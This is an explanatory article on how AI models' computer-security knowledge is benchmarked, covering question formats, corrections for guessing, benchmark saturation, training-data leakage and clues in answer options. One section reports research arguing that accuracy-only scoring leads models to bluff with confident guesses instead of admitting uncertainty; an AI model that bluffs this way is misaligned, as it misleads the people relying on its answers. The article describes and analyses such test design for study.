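# Multiple-choice, written and interactive tests of AI models' security knowledge

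## What formats are used to test a model's security knowledge?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help with parts of computer security, the work of protecting computers, networks and accounts from unauthorized use. Researchers test the models' security knowledge in four formats. A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, and the model picks one. For an open-ended question, the model answers in its own words. A supplied-evidence question comes with the material needed to answer it, such as a report or an extract from a computer's records. In an interactive task, the model has to gather the evidence itself by taking an action, seeing the result and deciding what to do next. The same model can do well in one format and badly in another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

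### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be given the same test. Researchers often describe it as a dataset plus a metric. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that this description leaves out most of the process that produces a score. That process includes the wording of the prompt, the settings under which the model generates text, the program that extracts an answer from that text, the scoring rule and the averaging. The software that prompts the model and collects its answers is called the harness, and the reference answers are called the answer key. When a model answers in free text, a second language model, called a judge model, often marks the answers. The eight security benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues examined contain 48,662 scored questions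 in total, including 100 in the computer-security part of MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 30,000 in RedSage-Bench.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Test writers draw on three public standards for describing vulnerabilities. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, puts the total in the hundreds of thousands. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the underlying types of mistake, such as a program handing over data without checking who is asking. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. These standards give test writers a ready-made answer key. For example, a test can show the model a description of a flaw, ask for its CWE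 type, and compare the reply with the official entry.

ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers attackers' behaviour. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base grounded in real-world observations. Its "tactics" are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as persistence (keeping access to a machine after first getting in), and its "techniques" are the concrete methods for achieving them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October 2026, brought back a mobile technique last seen in version 11, so an answer key written between those versions would now be out of date on that technique.

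A log is a computer's record of what happens on it, such as which program opened a file or which address an account signed in from. Detection software watches the logs and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Staff in a security operations centre receive the alerts and start with triage, which means sorting real attacks from false alarms. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, describe teams overwhelmed by false alarms. The volume of logs is at least as big a problem, as one three-minute recording in their test data runs to about 1.8 million lines.

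Security trainees also practise on capture-the-flag challenges. The player breaks into a practice system, finds a hidden string of characters (the flag) and submits it. Marking is easy because it only requires checking whether the string matches. An incident investigation is harder to mark because it has several goals. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) lists finding out who was involved, where the incident occurred and how it unfolded.

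### Theoretical, practical and applied knowledge

In 2024 researchers from OpenAI and the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed sorting the knowledge such tests measure into three kinds. Their paper, *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, starts from how one would examine a human security worker. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity* defines theoretical knowledge as foundational, textbook information, practical knowledge as the ability to solve self-contained security problems, and applied knowledge as the ability to achieve higher-level objectives in open-ended situations. For example, defining a forged email takes theoretical knowledge, spotting the forgery in a given message takes practical knowledge, and finding out what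 the sender went on to do inside the company takes applied knowledge.

The researchers complained that testing had not moved beyond theoretical knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had already done very well on a common exam in penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), but this did not show whether it could do the job. Sam Perl, one of the researchers, asked of such a model, "does it know how to deploy it correctly in the right order"? In a summary reprinted by the news site OODA Loop, the researchers write that most security tasks worth evaluating are too complex for multiple-choice questions, and warn that success on a subtask does not always go with success on the whole task.

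The better tests were hard to build at the time because there were no tools for generating enough practical scenarios or for letting a model act on a running system. Some of the imbalance toward knowledge questions remains. Berriche and colleagues classed over 95% of the questions in four of their eight benchmarks as knowledge rather than analysis, though in one other, AthenaBench, the proportions were reversed.

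*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts 345 points of expert knowledge into factual, conceptual and procedural. *CS-Eval* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses levels of knowledge, capability and application. The Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI division is the most useful for comparing formats because it is based on what the person or model has to do.

A question's format does not fully determine whether it tests recall or practical problem-solving. One multiple-choice question in CS-Eval shows program code with four marked positions, and the model must choose where to insert a fix that stops users from reaching data they are not authorized to see. An open-ended question can test only whether the model remembers a definition.

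### One incident in four formats

In an invented example, a shipping company has forty office staff. At 09:14 on a Tuesday, they all receive an email that poses as the IT helpdesk and links to a fake sign-in page. This is phishing, a message that tricks people into giving away something such as a password. Lindqvist, Mensah and Costa follow the link, but only Mensah types in a password. At 09:52 somebody signs in as Mensah from a country where the company has no staff, on a device the company has no record of, and at 10:05 sets up a rule that forwards incoming invoices to an outside address. Lindqvist also signs in from abroad that morning, but from a hotel, on the usual company laptop. The analyst has to identify the account that the attacker controls. The correct answer is Mensah's, but an analyst could wrongly choose Lindqvist's because of the link and the sign-in from abroad.

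The multiple-choice version of this task might read: "After a phishing email, which record would best show whose account the attacker has taken over?" The options are the list of people who received the email, the sign-in log for the following hour, the update history of the antivirus program and the company's password policy. The model answers with one letter. Mensah no longer appears in the task, because nobody could name the account without evidence, so the question is only about method. The test-setter has already worked out the right step and listed it with three poorer ones, so a model that guesses blindly is right one time in four. An article from the RSA Conference, a security-industry event, describes this as recognising an answer rather than recalling it, and reports that accuracy drops substantially when the options are removed from the same questions.

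Multi-select questions, in which several options may be right, are harder to answer by guessing. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave credit only when a model chose every correct option and no incorrect one.

Without the options, the prompt reads, "Staff have received a phishing email. How would you find out whose account, if anyone's, the attacker now controls?" The model must think of the sign-in log unaided and explain what to look for in it, such as an unfamiliar device soon after somebody followed the link. A very good answer would also warn about travellers like Lindqvist. The test-setter has still supplied the diagnosis by telling the model that the email was phishing.

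Open-ended questions move much of the work to marking, because good answers differ in wording and content and the marker has to decide which ones count. Yu and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a reference and score it 1 or 0. Under this rule, a partly correct answer, such as one that names the right log but omits devices, gets either full marks or none, depending on the judge model.

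A question can use the Mensah case if it includes the evidence. Suppose the model gets the alert, the text of the email and sixty log lines from 09:00 to 10:30, covering the three people who followed the link. It must name the account, and perhaps point to the lines that support the answer. The model has to read the logs carefully, because two accounts have foreign sign-ins and only the device distinguishes them. But the test-setter has already done a good part of the analyst's work by choosing the relevant logs, cutting them to ninety minutes, leaving out thirty-seven employees and making sure that what remains contains the answer.

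AuditBench, a log-reading benchmark by Anand and colleagues, similarly starts with an analyst who already has an alert or another pointer to a limited set of log lines. However, there may not have been an attack, and in 15 of the 51 scenarios the activity is entirely harmless.

For the interactive version the model starts with one sentence, that several staff have reported an odd email, and with access to the company's log database. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. It might proceed as follows:

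1. It searches the email log and finds forty recipients.
2. It searches the record of followed links, which leaves three names.
3. It pulls the sign-ins for those three and sees two from abroad.
4. It looks up the devices and clears Lindqvist.
5. It checks Mensah's mailbox, finds the forwarding rule and submits the name.

An agent can go wrong at every step. A faulty query may return nothing, an overly broad one may return ten thousand lines, and an agent that stops after the third step may well wrongly name Lindqvist. Even so, the test-setter has already gathered the logs in one place, chosen the tools and usually capped the number of steps. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that queried a simulated company's logs.

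A question's wording can also reveal facts the model is supposed to find for itself. "Which account did the attacker take over?" reveals that there was a takeover and that it involved one account. Jajodia and colleagues met this problem when they adapted exercises for junior analysts into SIABench, a benchmark of incident investigations. One exercise asked for the address responsible for a port scan (a systematic probe of a machine for open entry points), which presumes that a scan took place. They rewrote it to ask first whether there was any evidence of scanning. They also removed counts, because a model asked for the attacker's two addresses can stop looking once it has found two.

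### From exam questions to investigations

Exam-style question sets came first. SecEval and SecQA appeared in 2023 and CyberMetric in 2024, the last with 10,000 questions according to the review *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Their makers used language models to write questions from textbooks and other technical documents. Keppler and colleagues found that the best models now come close to full marks on some of the older sets, so those sets are poor at telling strong models apart. Capture-the-flag collections such as the NYU CTF Dataset and Cybench, both from 2024, test models on practice systems. Scores on challenges of this kind also rose quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Neither kind of test had much to do with the daily work of a security operations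 centre. Microsoft (2025) presented ExCyTIn-Bench as different from both multiple-choice questions and tests that supply static evidence. SIABench followed in March 2026 with 25 incidents to investigate and 135 alerts to triage. In Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, also from 2026, an agent reads published reports on attacks, explores logs and writes a rule to detect the attack, earning part of its score at intermediate stages. Exam-style sets are still being made, such as CyberCertBench (April 2026), which Keppler and colleagues built from questions for professional certificates.

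Benchmarks often mix the formats, and CS-Eval alone has five types of question. In their plain forms they compare as follows.

| Format | What the model gets | What the model produces | Usual marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | A question and a list of options | One option, or several in a multi-select question | Exact match with the answer key |
| Open-ended | A question alone | An answer in its own words | A person or a judge model compares it with a reference answer |
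| Supplied-evidence | A question with the report, log extract or description needed to answer it | A finding, sometimes with the lines that support it | Comparison with known facts, such as an account name or a time; a judge model for explanations |
| Interactive | A starting point, tools and a limit on steps | A series of actions and a final answer, flag or detection rule | A check of the final result, in some benchmarks with partial credit for checkpoints |

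## What does a multiple-choice score show?

A multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which a model picked the option in the answer key. People usually treat it as a measure of how much the model knows. This depends on assumptions about the questions and about what the model does when it doesn't know an answer, and in computer security those assumptions are wrong often enough to matter.

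### What the format assumes

A multiple-choice question is meant to have exactly one right answer. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that this can be doubtful, using an item from CTIBench, a question set on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). The item asks which strategy "aims to create an allowlist for valid input" (a list of the only inputs a program accepts). The options are converting data to a standard form, assuming all input is malicious, testing the decoding process, and regular audits. Five older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, chose the first option, but the answer key gives the second. None of the four really describes an allowlist. The key is defensible, because assuming that input is malicious is a reason to have an allowlist, but a wrong answer here is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand allowlists.

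The wrong options also have to be plausible. In the earlier question about which record would best show whose account a phisher has taken over, if the test-setter replaced the password policy with the canteen menu, everyone would rule out the menu, leaving only three options to choose from.

A third assumption is that the answer doesn't depend on context. *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) reports that one draft question was "Which web server dominates the market according to web surveys?" The right answer was Apache in 2015 and Nginx by 2024. The answer to a question about what to do first in an incident also depends on context, such as the company and the logs it keeps. Test-setters can write the context into the question or stick to facts that hold everywhere, such as definitions and standard port numbers. The second option is easier, which may be one reason so many of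 these question sets lean toward recall.

Finally, the format doesn't distinguish recognising an answer from knowing it, and analysts at work don't have four options to choose from. One sign of this problem is the drop in accuracy that the RSA Conference article describes when the options are removed. Models can also sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question.

### Why testers keep using it

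A program can mark the answers by comparing letters, so marking takes little effort and leaves little room for opinion. Keppler, Kunz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, defend the format because its measurements are deterministic and it fits the way people already sit exams. A certification exam also has a pass mark against which to compare a model's score.

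Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, so the tests can also be long. SecEval, for example, has more than two thousand questions in nine areas, from cryptography to penetration testing, according to *RedSage* (2026). The score on a longer test depends less on which questions happen to be chosen. Berriche and colleagues put the margin of error at about 7.5 percentage points either way on the 100 computer-security questions of MMLU, and at about 0.4 points on the 30,000 of RedSage-Bench. An interactive test with a few dozen incidents cannot be nearly that precise.

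Extending a test to more security topics often adds little new information about the models. Berriche and colleagues scored ten models on 23 security tasks, most of them multiple-choice or similarly short-answer, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. Models that did better on one task mostly did better on the others.

A model's score can vary between runs of the same test because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how much, and at zero the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. Tihanyi and colleagues left the randomness on and saw the same model's score move by up to three or four points between runs.

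### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some right answers are luck, and there is a standard way to estimate how many. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and always gets those right. On the remaining 1 − *k* it picks blindly among *n* options, and is right one time in *n*. Its observed score *p* is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

Multiplying through by *n* gives *np* = *nk* + 1 − *k*. Collecting the terms in *k* gives *np* − 1 = *k*(*n* − 1), and so

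*k* = (*np* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

With four options and a score of 70%, *k* is (2.8 − 1)/3, or 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the model answers 60 correctly from knowledge and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of them right.

The correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged, as long as they all answer every question and the number of options stays the same. With four options, a one-point difference in observed score becomes a difference of one and a third points in estimated knowledge. The correction also helps to check very low scores. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 25% on the 80-question version of CyberMetric, which has four options per question, so its estimated knowledge is zero. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 5%, for which the formula gives an impossible minus 27%. The most likely explanation is that the model did not return its answers in a form the marking program could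 read.

The formula assumes blind guessing, so it overestimates *k* for a model that can rule out some wrong options. Suppose a second model can answer only 40 of the 100 questions without guessing, but can rule out two wrong options on each of the other 60. It guesses at random between the remaining two, gets 30 right, and also scores 70%. The formula still gives 60%, but the correct equation for this model, *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, gives 40%.

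In the phishing question, a model might well rule out the antivirus history and the password policy, because neither records who signed in, and then guess between the list of recipients and the sign-in log. This partial knowledge deserves some credit, but it means the corrected score is no longer the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. The score alone also doesn't show how often the model was choosing between two options and how often among four.

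Attractive wrong options, by contrast, lower scores. Five random guesses at the CTIBench question would match the answer key about once on average, but all five models chose the same wrong option.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Examiners can instead deal with guessing while the test is going on, by taking off points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1/(*n* − 1), a blind guess is worth

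(1/*n*) × 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × 1/(*n* − 1) = 1/*n* − 1/*n* = 0

on average. With four options the penalty is a third of a point. The model that knows 60 answers and guesses at 40 gains ten points from its lucky guesses, loses ten from the thirty unlucky ones, and ends on 60. If a model answers everything, this is the same number that the correction formula gives. The difference is that a model can now leave the 40 questions blank and also end on 60, so it has nothing to gain from bluffing. It still pays to guess with some knowledge. After ruling out two of the four options, a guess is worth 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/3), or a third of a point.

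Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that failing to penalise wrong answers is harmful because it rewards guessing. Under accuracy-only scoring, a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Whatever a model believes, some answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

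One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The classical penalty sets *t* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. This threshold is very low, only 25% for a question with four options. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points.

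The stricter version suits security work better. Suppose a model has seen the sign-in logs but is evenly split on whether the attacker controls Mensah's account or Lindqvist's. Under accuracy-only scoring, naming either account earns half a point on average, and saying that the evidence doesn't settle it earns nothing. At a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, the same guess averages 0.5 − (0.5 × 9), or minus 4 points. A company would probably prefer the second scoring, because acting on a wrong guess means locking the wrong account and leaving the attacker in control of the other.

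Kalai and colleagues admit that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that telling the model the threshold matters more than where it is set, because the model's best policy is then always to answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain. National exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT have similarly penalized wrong answers.

The mathematics is sound, but applying it to how models actually behave relies on an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results. They also trace false answers partly to the first stage of training, where benchmark scoring plays no role. Still, the incentive exists in security testing, because CyberMetric and the newer CyberCertBench both score by accuracy, so a blank answer scores zero, the same as a wrong one.

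### CyberMetric and its human volunteers

Tihanyi and colleagues built CyberMetric largely with language models. They cut more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers into passages of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote ten questions from each passage, 11,000 in all. Another model, Falcon-180B, and human readers together removed about 4% as garbled or irrelevant. After further cleaning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral's Mixtral checked the proposed answers, and human experts reviewed every question that any of these models flagged.

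That review took more than 200 hours. Besides outdated questions like the one on web servers, the experts found questions with several correct answers and questions that repeated errors from respected sources. Others made no sense without the source, because they began with phrases like "As per table 2". The team estimates that 2–3% of the 10,000 questions in the final set are still faulty. A model with perfect knowledge would lose points on those, so a score very close to 100% on the full set would be suspicious. Experts checked every question in two smaller versions, of 80 and 500 questions.

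Using models as checkers may have slightly biased the full set. If all three checkers accepted a wrong answer, an expert may never have reviewed it. The three best of the 25 models tested, GPT-4o, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, were two of the checkers and a closely related model to the third.

For the human comparison, 30 volunteers took the 80-question version, which they were meant to answer from memory. The researchers disqualified two people with no security experience who had scored above 80% by using GPT-3.5; 92% of their mistakes matched the model's. Among the rest, the 19 with security experience averaged 72% and the nine beginners averaged 47%. Corrected for guessing, the averages are roughly 63% and 29%, so the test does separate people who know the subject from people who don't.

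The best volunteer, who had a doctorate and three security certifications, got 71 questions right. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had written the questions, got 72, and GPT-4o got 77.

GPT-4o therefore beat the best person by six questions. This is a real lead in recall, but the conditions favoured the model. The volunteers came through the researchers' own contacts, had not prepared, and could not look anything up, although security professionals do so all the time at work. The comparison supports the claim that the best models of 2024 could recall more of the written material of computer security than most practitioners can, but it did not require the models or the volunteers to use that material.

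### CyberCertBench and the limits of general knowledge

For CyberCertBench, Keppler and colleagues wanted more specialised questions than the older sets contain. They collected 437 from websites where people share practice material for professional certificates, removed duplicates and questions that relied on images, and checked every answer by hand. The questions fall into four groups:

- Cisco: 200 questions on general networking and its security.
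- Fortinet NSE: 141 on setting up and managing the products of one security company, Fortinet.
- Fortinet ICS/SCADA: 43 on the general ideas behind protecting industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids and factories.
- ISA/IEC 62443: 53 on a particular series of formal standards for securing such systems.

They gave 45 models five solved examples before each question and set the temperature to zero. Their line for human expert level is 80%, a typical pass mark for these certificates. No people sat this test, so "expert level" here means a passing grade. A selection of the results, in per cent:

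| Model | Cisco | Fortinet NSE | Fortinet ICS/SCADA | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5 | 61.7 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.5 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 59.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.5 | 61.0 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 53.2 | 88.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 51.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 |

On the Cisco questions, 14 of the 45 models reach 80%. Many models, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, also pass on the general industrial questions, so industrial systems are not in themselves the obstacle. Accuracy falls when a question depends on the exact wording of a standard or the behaviour of one company's product. Keppler and colleagues cite questions about which activities belong to the "assess" phase of the standard's security lifecycle and which routing rule takes precedence in a Fortinet network. They suggest that models' training text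 contains plenty of general material but rather little of this kind.

That explanation is plausible, and the Fortinet NSE results fit it. GPT-5 beats GPT-3.5 Turbo there by only 1.4 points, or two questions, despite being far better at nearly everything else. But the scoring may also account for some of the shortfall, because it gives no credit for partial knowledge. Keppler and colleagues describe the hardest Fortinet NSE questions as often asking for several options at once, and a model that finds two of three correct options scores zero.

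Scores on small groups of questions also call for caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model to pass on the ISA/IEC standard, with 43 right answers out of 53, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 each had 41. A difference of two questions is too small to show that one model knows the standard well enough for a certificate and the other two don't.

Keppler and colleagues tried to find out what makes a question hard by having GPT-5 read easy, medium and hard questions and describe each group. According to its descriptions, easy questions require a definition, medium ones require applying an idea, and hard ones require vendor details or formal standards. These descriptions make sense, but they predict difficulty only slightly better than chance. When GPT-5 used them to sort questions it had not seen, it averaged 39% on F1, a measure of sorting accuracy, where chance gives 33%.

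They also made a harder version by dropping every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, which removed about half the questions. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly, while Ministral 3B's fell from 62% to 18%. Ministral was one of the three models used for the filtering, so its fall was largely a result of how the questions were selected.

### When a test stops separating models

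Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term only when the differences between the top models are within the margin of error and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. They examined 60 language-model benchmarks from many fields and found that 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

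Their index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much of it could be chance. The index is 1 when the top five are level and falls toward 0 as they spread out. For the scores published by Keppler and colleagues, it is about 0.80 on the 80-question CyberMetric and about 0.98 on Fortinet NSE. Both count as high, but they mean different things. CyberMetric's top five score between 97.5% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for a higher score. Fortinet NSE's top five have stagnated between 59.6% and 62.4%, a difference of four questions, and a better model could still score well above them.

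The index penalizes short tests. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so 141 questions count as about 12. The 0.98 partly reflects that choice.

Models have little room left to improve on the general security sets. In *FUSE* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, none of them recent, all score above 98% on 75 public multiple-choice questions. The newest detailed scores come from Berriche and colleagues, who ran their models in April and May 2026 and collected and marked the answers uniformly. On the 500-question CyberMetric, GPT-5.4 scored 96.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.2%, and Qwen3.6, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 95.6%. GPT-4o had already scored 93.4% in 2024. On the MMLU computer-security questions, the three newer models scored between 87% and 90%, a difference well inside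 the margin of error. Their scores still differ more on SecEval, at 82.0% for GPT-5.4, 74.2% for Qwen3.6 and 71.8% for Sonnet 4.6, but many SecEval questions have several right options and no credit for finding only some of them.

For still newer models, developers have largely moved on from multiple-choice tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a review from August, lists security results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all from hands-on tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Saturation isn't necessarily a failure. If the questions were good, it means that models have learned what the questions cover, and the score can still reveal a weak model, though it can't help anyone choose between two strong ones.

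### Questions that leak into training

A model can also score high because the test questions and answers were in its training data, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Models train on huge amounts of web text, and popular question sets circulate on the web. A model trained on a question and its answer may get it right without the knowledge the question is meant to test.

Keppler, Kunz and colleagues looked for signs that models had trained on test questions by comparing their scores on MMLU's computer-security questions, which are widely available online, with their scores on 200 less widely copied Cisco questions. They ran each test five times, with the options in a different order each time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on both sets. Mistral Large 2, Qwen2 and especially Microsoft's Phi-3 did noticeably worse on the Cisco questions. The researchers took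 this as a possible sign that those models had trained on MMLU, but said they did not want to accuse any one company.

Difficulty could explain much of the same pattern. The Cisco questions are more technical and sometimes have several right answers, and a harder test usually lowers weaker models' scores more. The later CyberCertBench scores fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro does slightly better on Cisco than on MMLU (91.5% against 89%), while the small Gemma 2 9B drops from 74% on MMLU to 54.5% on Cisco. The scores of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, are harder to explain this way. It shares the top MMLU score of 91% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet but gets only 79% on Cisco, where the Claude model gets 89.5%. Leakage would produce a gap like that, but so would training that favoured general knowledge over networking, and outsiders can't tell which without access to the training data.

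Shuffling the options catches a model that has memorised "the answer is C", but not one that has memorised the text of the right option. Keeping the questions private is the more obvious defence. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, but the finding is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. For CyberCertBench, Keppler and colleagues release the question text only to researchers who ask for it. This keeps their cleaned-up version off the web, but the original questions were already public when they collected them.

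## What happens to the score when the options are removed?

Scores usually fall when a model has to answer in its own words. In the clearest paired test of security knowledge, they fell by 34 to 50 percentage points. Removing the options also makes some questions vaguer and requires a marker to decide which answers count, so the whole drop can't be attributed to missing knowledge.

### The same questions, asked twice

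*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a test built from 1,084 write-ups, which are players' published accounts of how they solved a challenge. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each write-up, and a DeepSeek model removed those that didn't fully match the source. GPT-4 then wrote a four-option question about each remaining piece. After more filtering, 1,996 questions remained. To make the open-ended versions, the researchers deleted the options and changed phrases such as "which of the below" to "what".

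In one item, someone can run commands on a machine but sees only whether each command succeeded or failed. The question is how to find out whether the current folder contains files whose names start with "f". The model picks one of four commands when options are given, but has to write a working command itself when they are removed.

The results, in per cent, with a column that applies the earlier correction for guessing:

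| Who answered | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 83.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-70b | 86.5 | 82.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 72.3 | 35.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.2 | 72.2 | 30.4 |
| Five students (samples) | 63.3 | 51.1 | 32.7 |

Blind guessing explains little of the drop in the models' scores when the options are removed. GPT-4o lost 37 points, and the correction for guessing accounts for only four of them. The students lost 31 points, and the correction accounts for 12, because they knew fewer answers and so had more questions to guess at.

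The models' ranking also changed. Llama-3-70b scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo with options, but 15 points lower without them, barely ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The students were undergraduate-level capture-the-flag players. Each had two hours to answer 90 multiple-choice and 30 open-ended questions, an average of one minute per question. Together they gave only 150 open-ended answers, so their score of 32.7% has a margin of error of at least seven or eight points. People marked these answers, while a judge model marked the models' answers, because Ji and colleagues expected a judge model to mark the students' very brief answers unfairly. The comparison between students and models is therefore less reliable without options than with them.

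Ji and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but are poor at matching it to a situation. This fits another of their results, that GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the open-ended questions from the easiest challenges and about 45% of those from the hardest. But answers to hard challenges are probably also longer and more specific, so a strict marker would be more likely to reject them even if the model had the right idea.

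All five models are from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are dated, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on the models of 2026. The closest study is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, in both formats. On MMLU, the multiple-choice scores were 9.2 points higher than the open-ended ones. On a second set, AI factual recall, there was no significant difference. The MMLU gap is much smaller than CTFKnow's, and guessing could explain a good part of it. At a multiple-choice score of 85%, for example, blind guesses would add five points. However, MMLU is a general exam, and most of its answers are not commands that have to work.

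### Clues in the options

The correction for guessing assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random among the four options. That is unlikely on CTFKnow, because Ji and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to give the wrong options "very obvious mistakes". They did this to avoid disputes over which answer was right.

It is possible to work out how much help the options would have to give to explain the whole gap. Suppose that GPT-4o really knew only the 50.7% of answers it could produce unaided, and got all of those right with options too. To reach 87.83%, it needed a success rate *x* on the remaining 49.3%, where

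0.507 + 0.493*x* = 0.8783

This gives *x* ≈ 0.75, so GPT-4o would have had to pick the right option on three out of four questions whose answers it didn't know. If it ruled out two wrong options each time, it would be right only half the time, so it would often have had to rule out all three. That is plausible on a test whose wrong options are supposed to be obviously wrong, though it wouldn't be on a carefully made exam.

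Hiding the question is a more direct way to look for clues in the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on new questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 83% with two options per question.

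These results show that the right options differ from the wrong ones in ways a program can learn, but not that a model taking the test normally uses those differences. Before its special training, the same small model still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice chance.

The right option seems especially easy to tell from the wrong ones when language models write the options. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the trained model scored 61% without seeing the questions. This is a concern for security tests because language models also wrote the options in CTFKnow, CyberMetric and RedSage-Bench.

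Some current models can exploit the options without special training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test from November 2026 on 8,128 legal questions, again with the question hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat chance by 24 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by 10.5, while three other models beat it by about three points or less. The questions had been public since 2024, so the models could have memorized them, but the researchers found no evidence that this explained the result. The advantage varies too much between models for a fixed deduction to remove it from every model's score.

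The same thing happens with video. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions about videos kept roughly half their accuracy when they couldn't see the video.

### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Even when the wrong options are plausible, a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, and a model may recognise an answer that it couldn't have produced. People do this too. Sanchez, in *Inside the AI Showdown Challenge by RSAC Labs*, describes a security quiz in which players lost more points the longer they took. They often chose multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides the password) when it was among the options, because they knew the term and that it was good practice.

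The best evidence on models comes from tests of general knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but couldn't retrieve. To check storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts.

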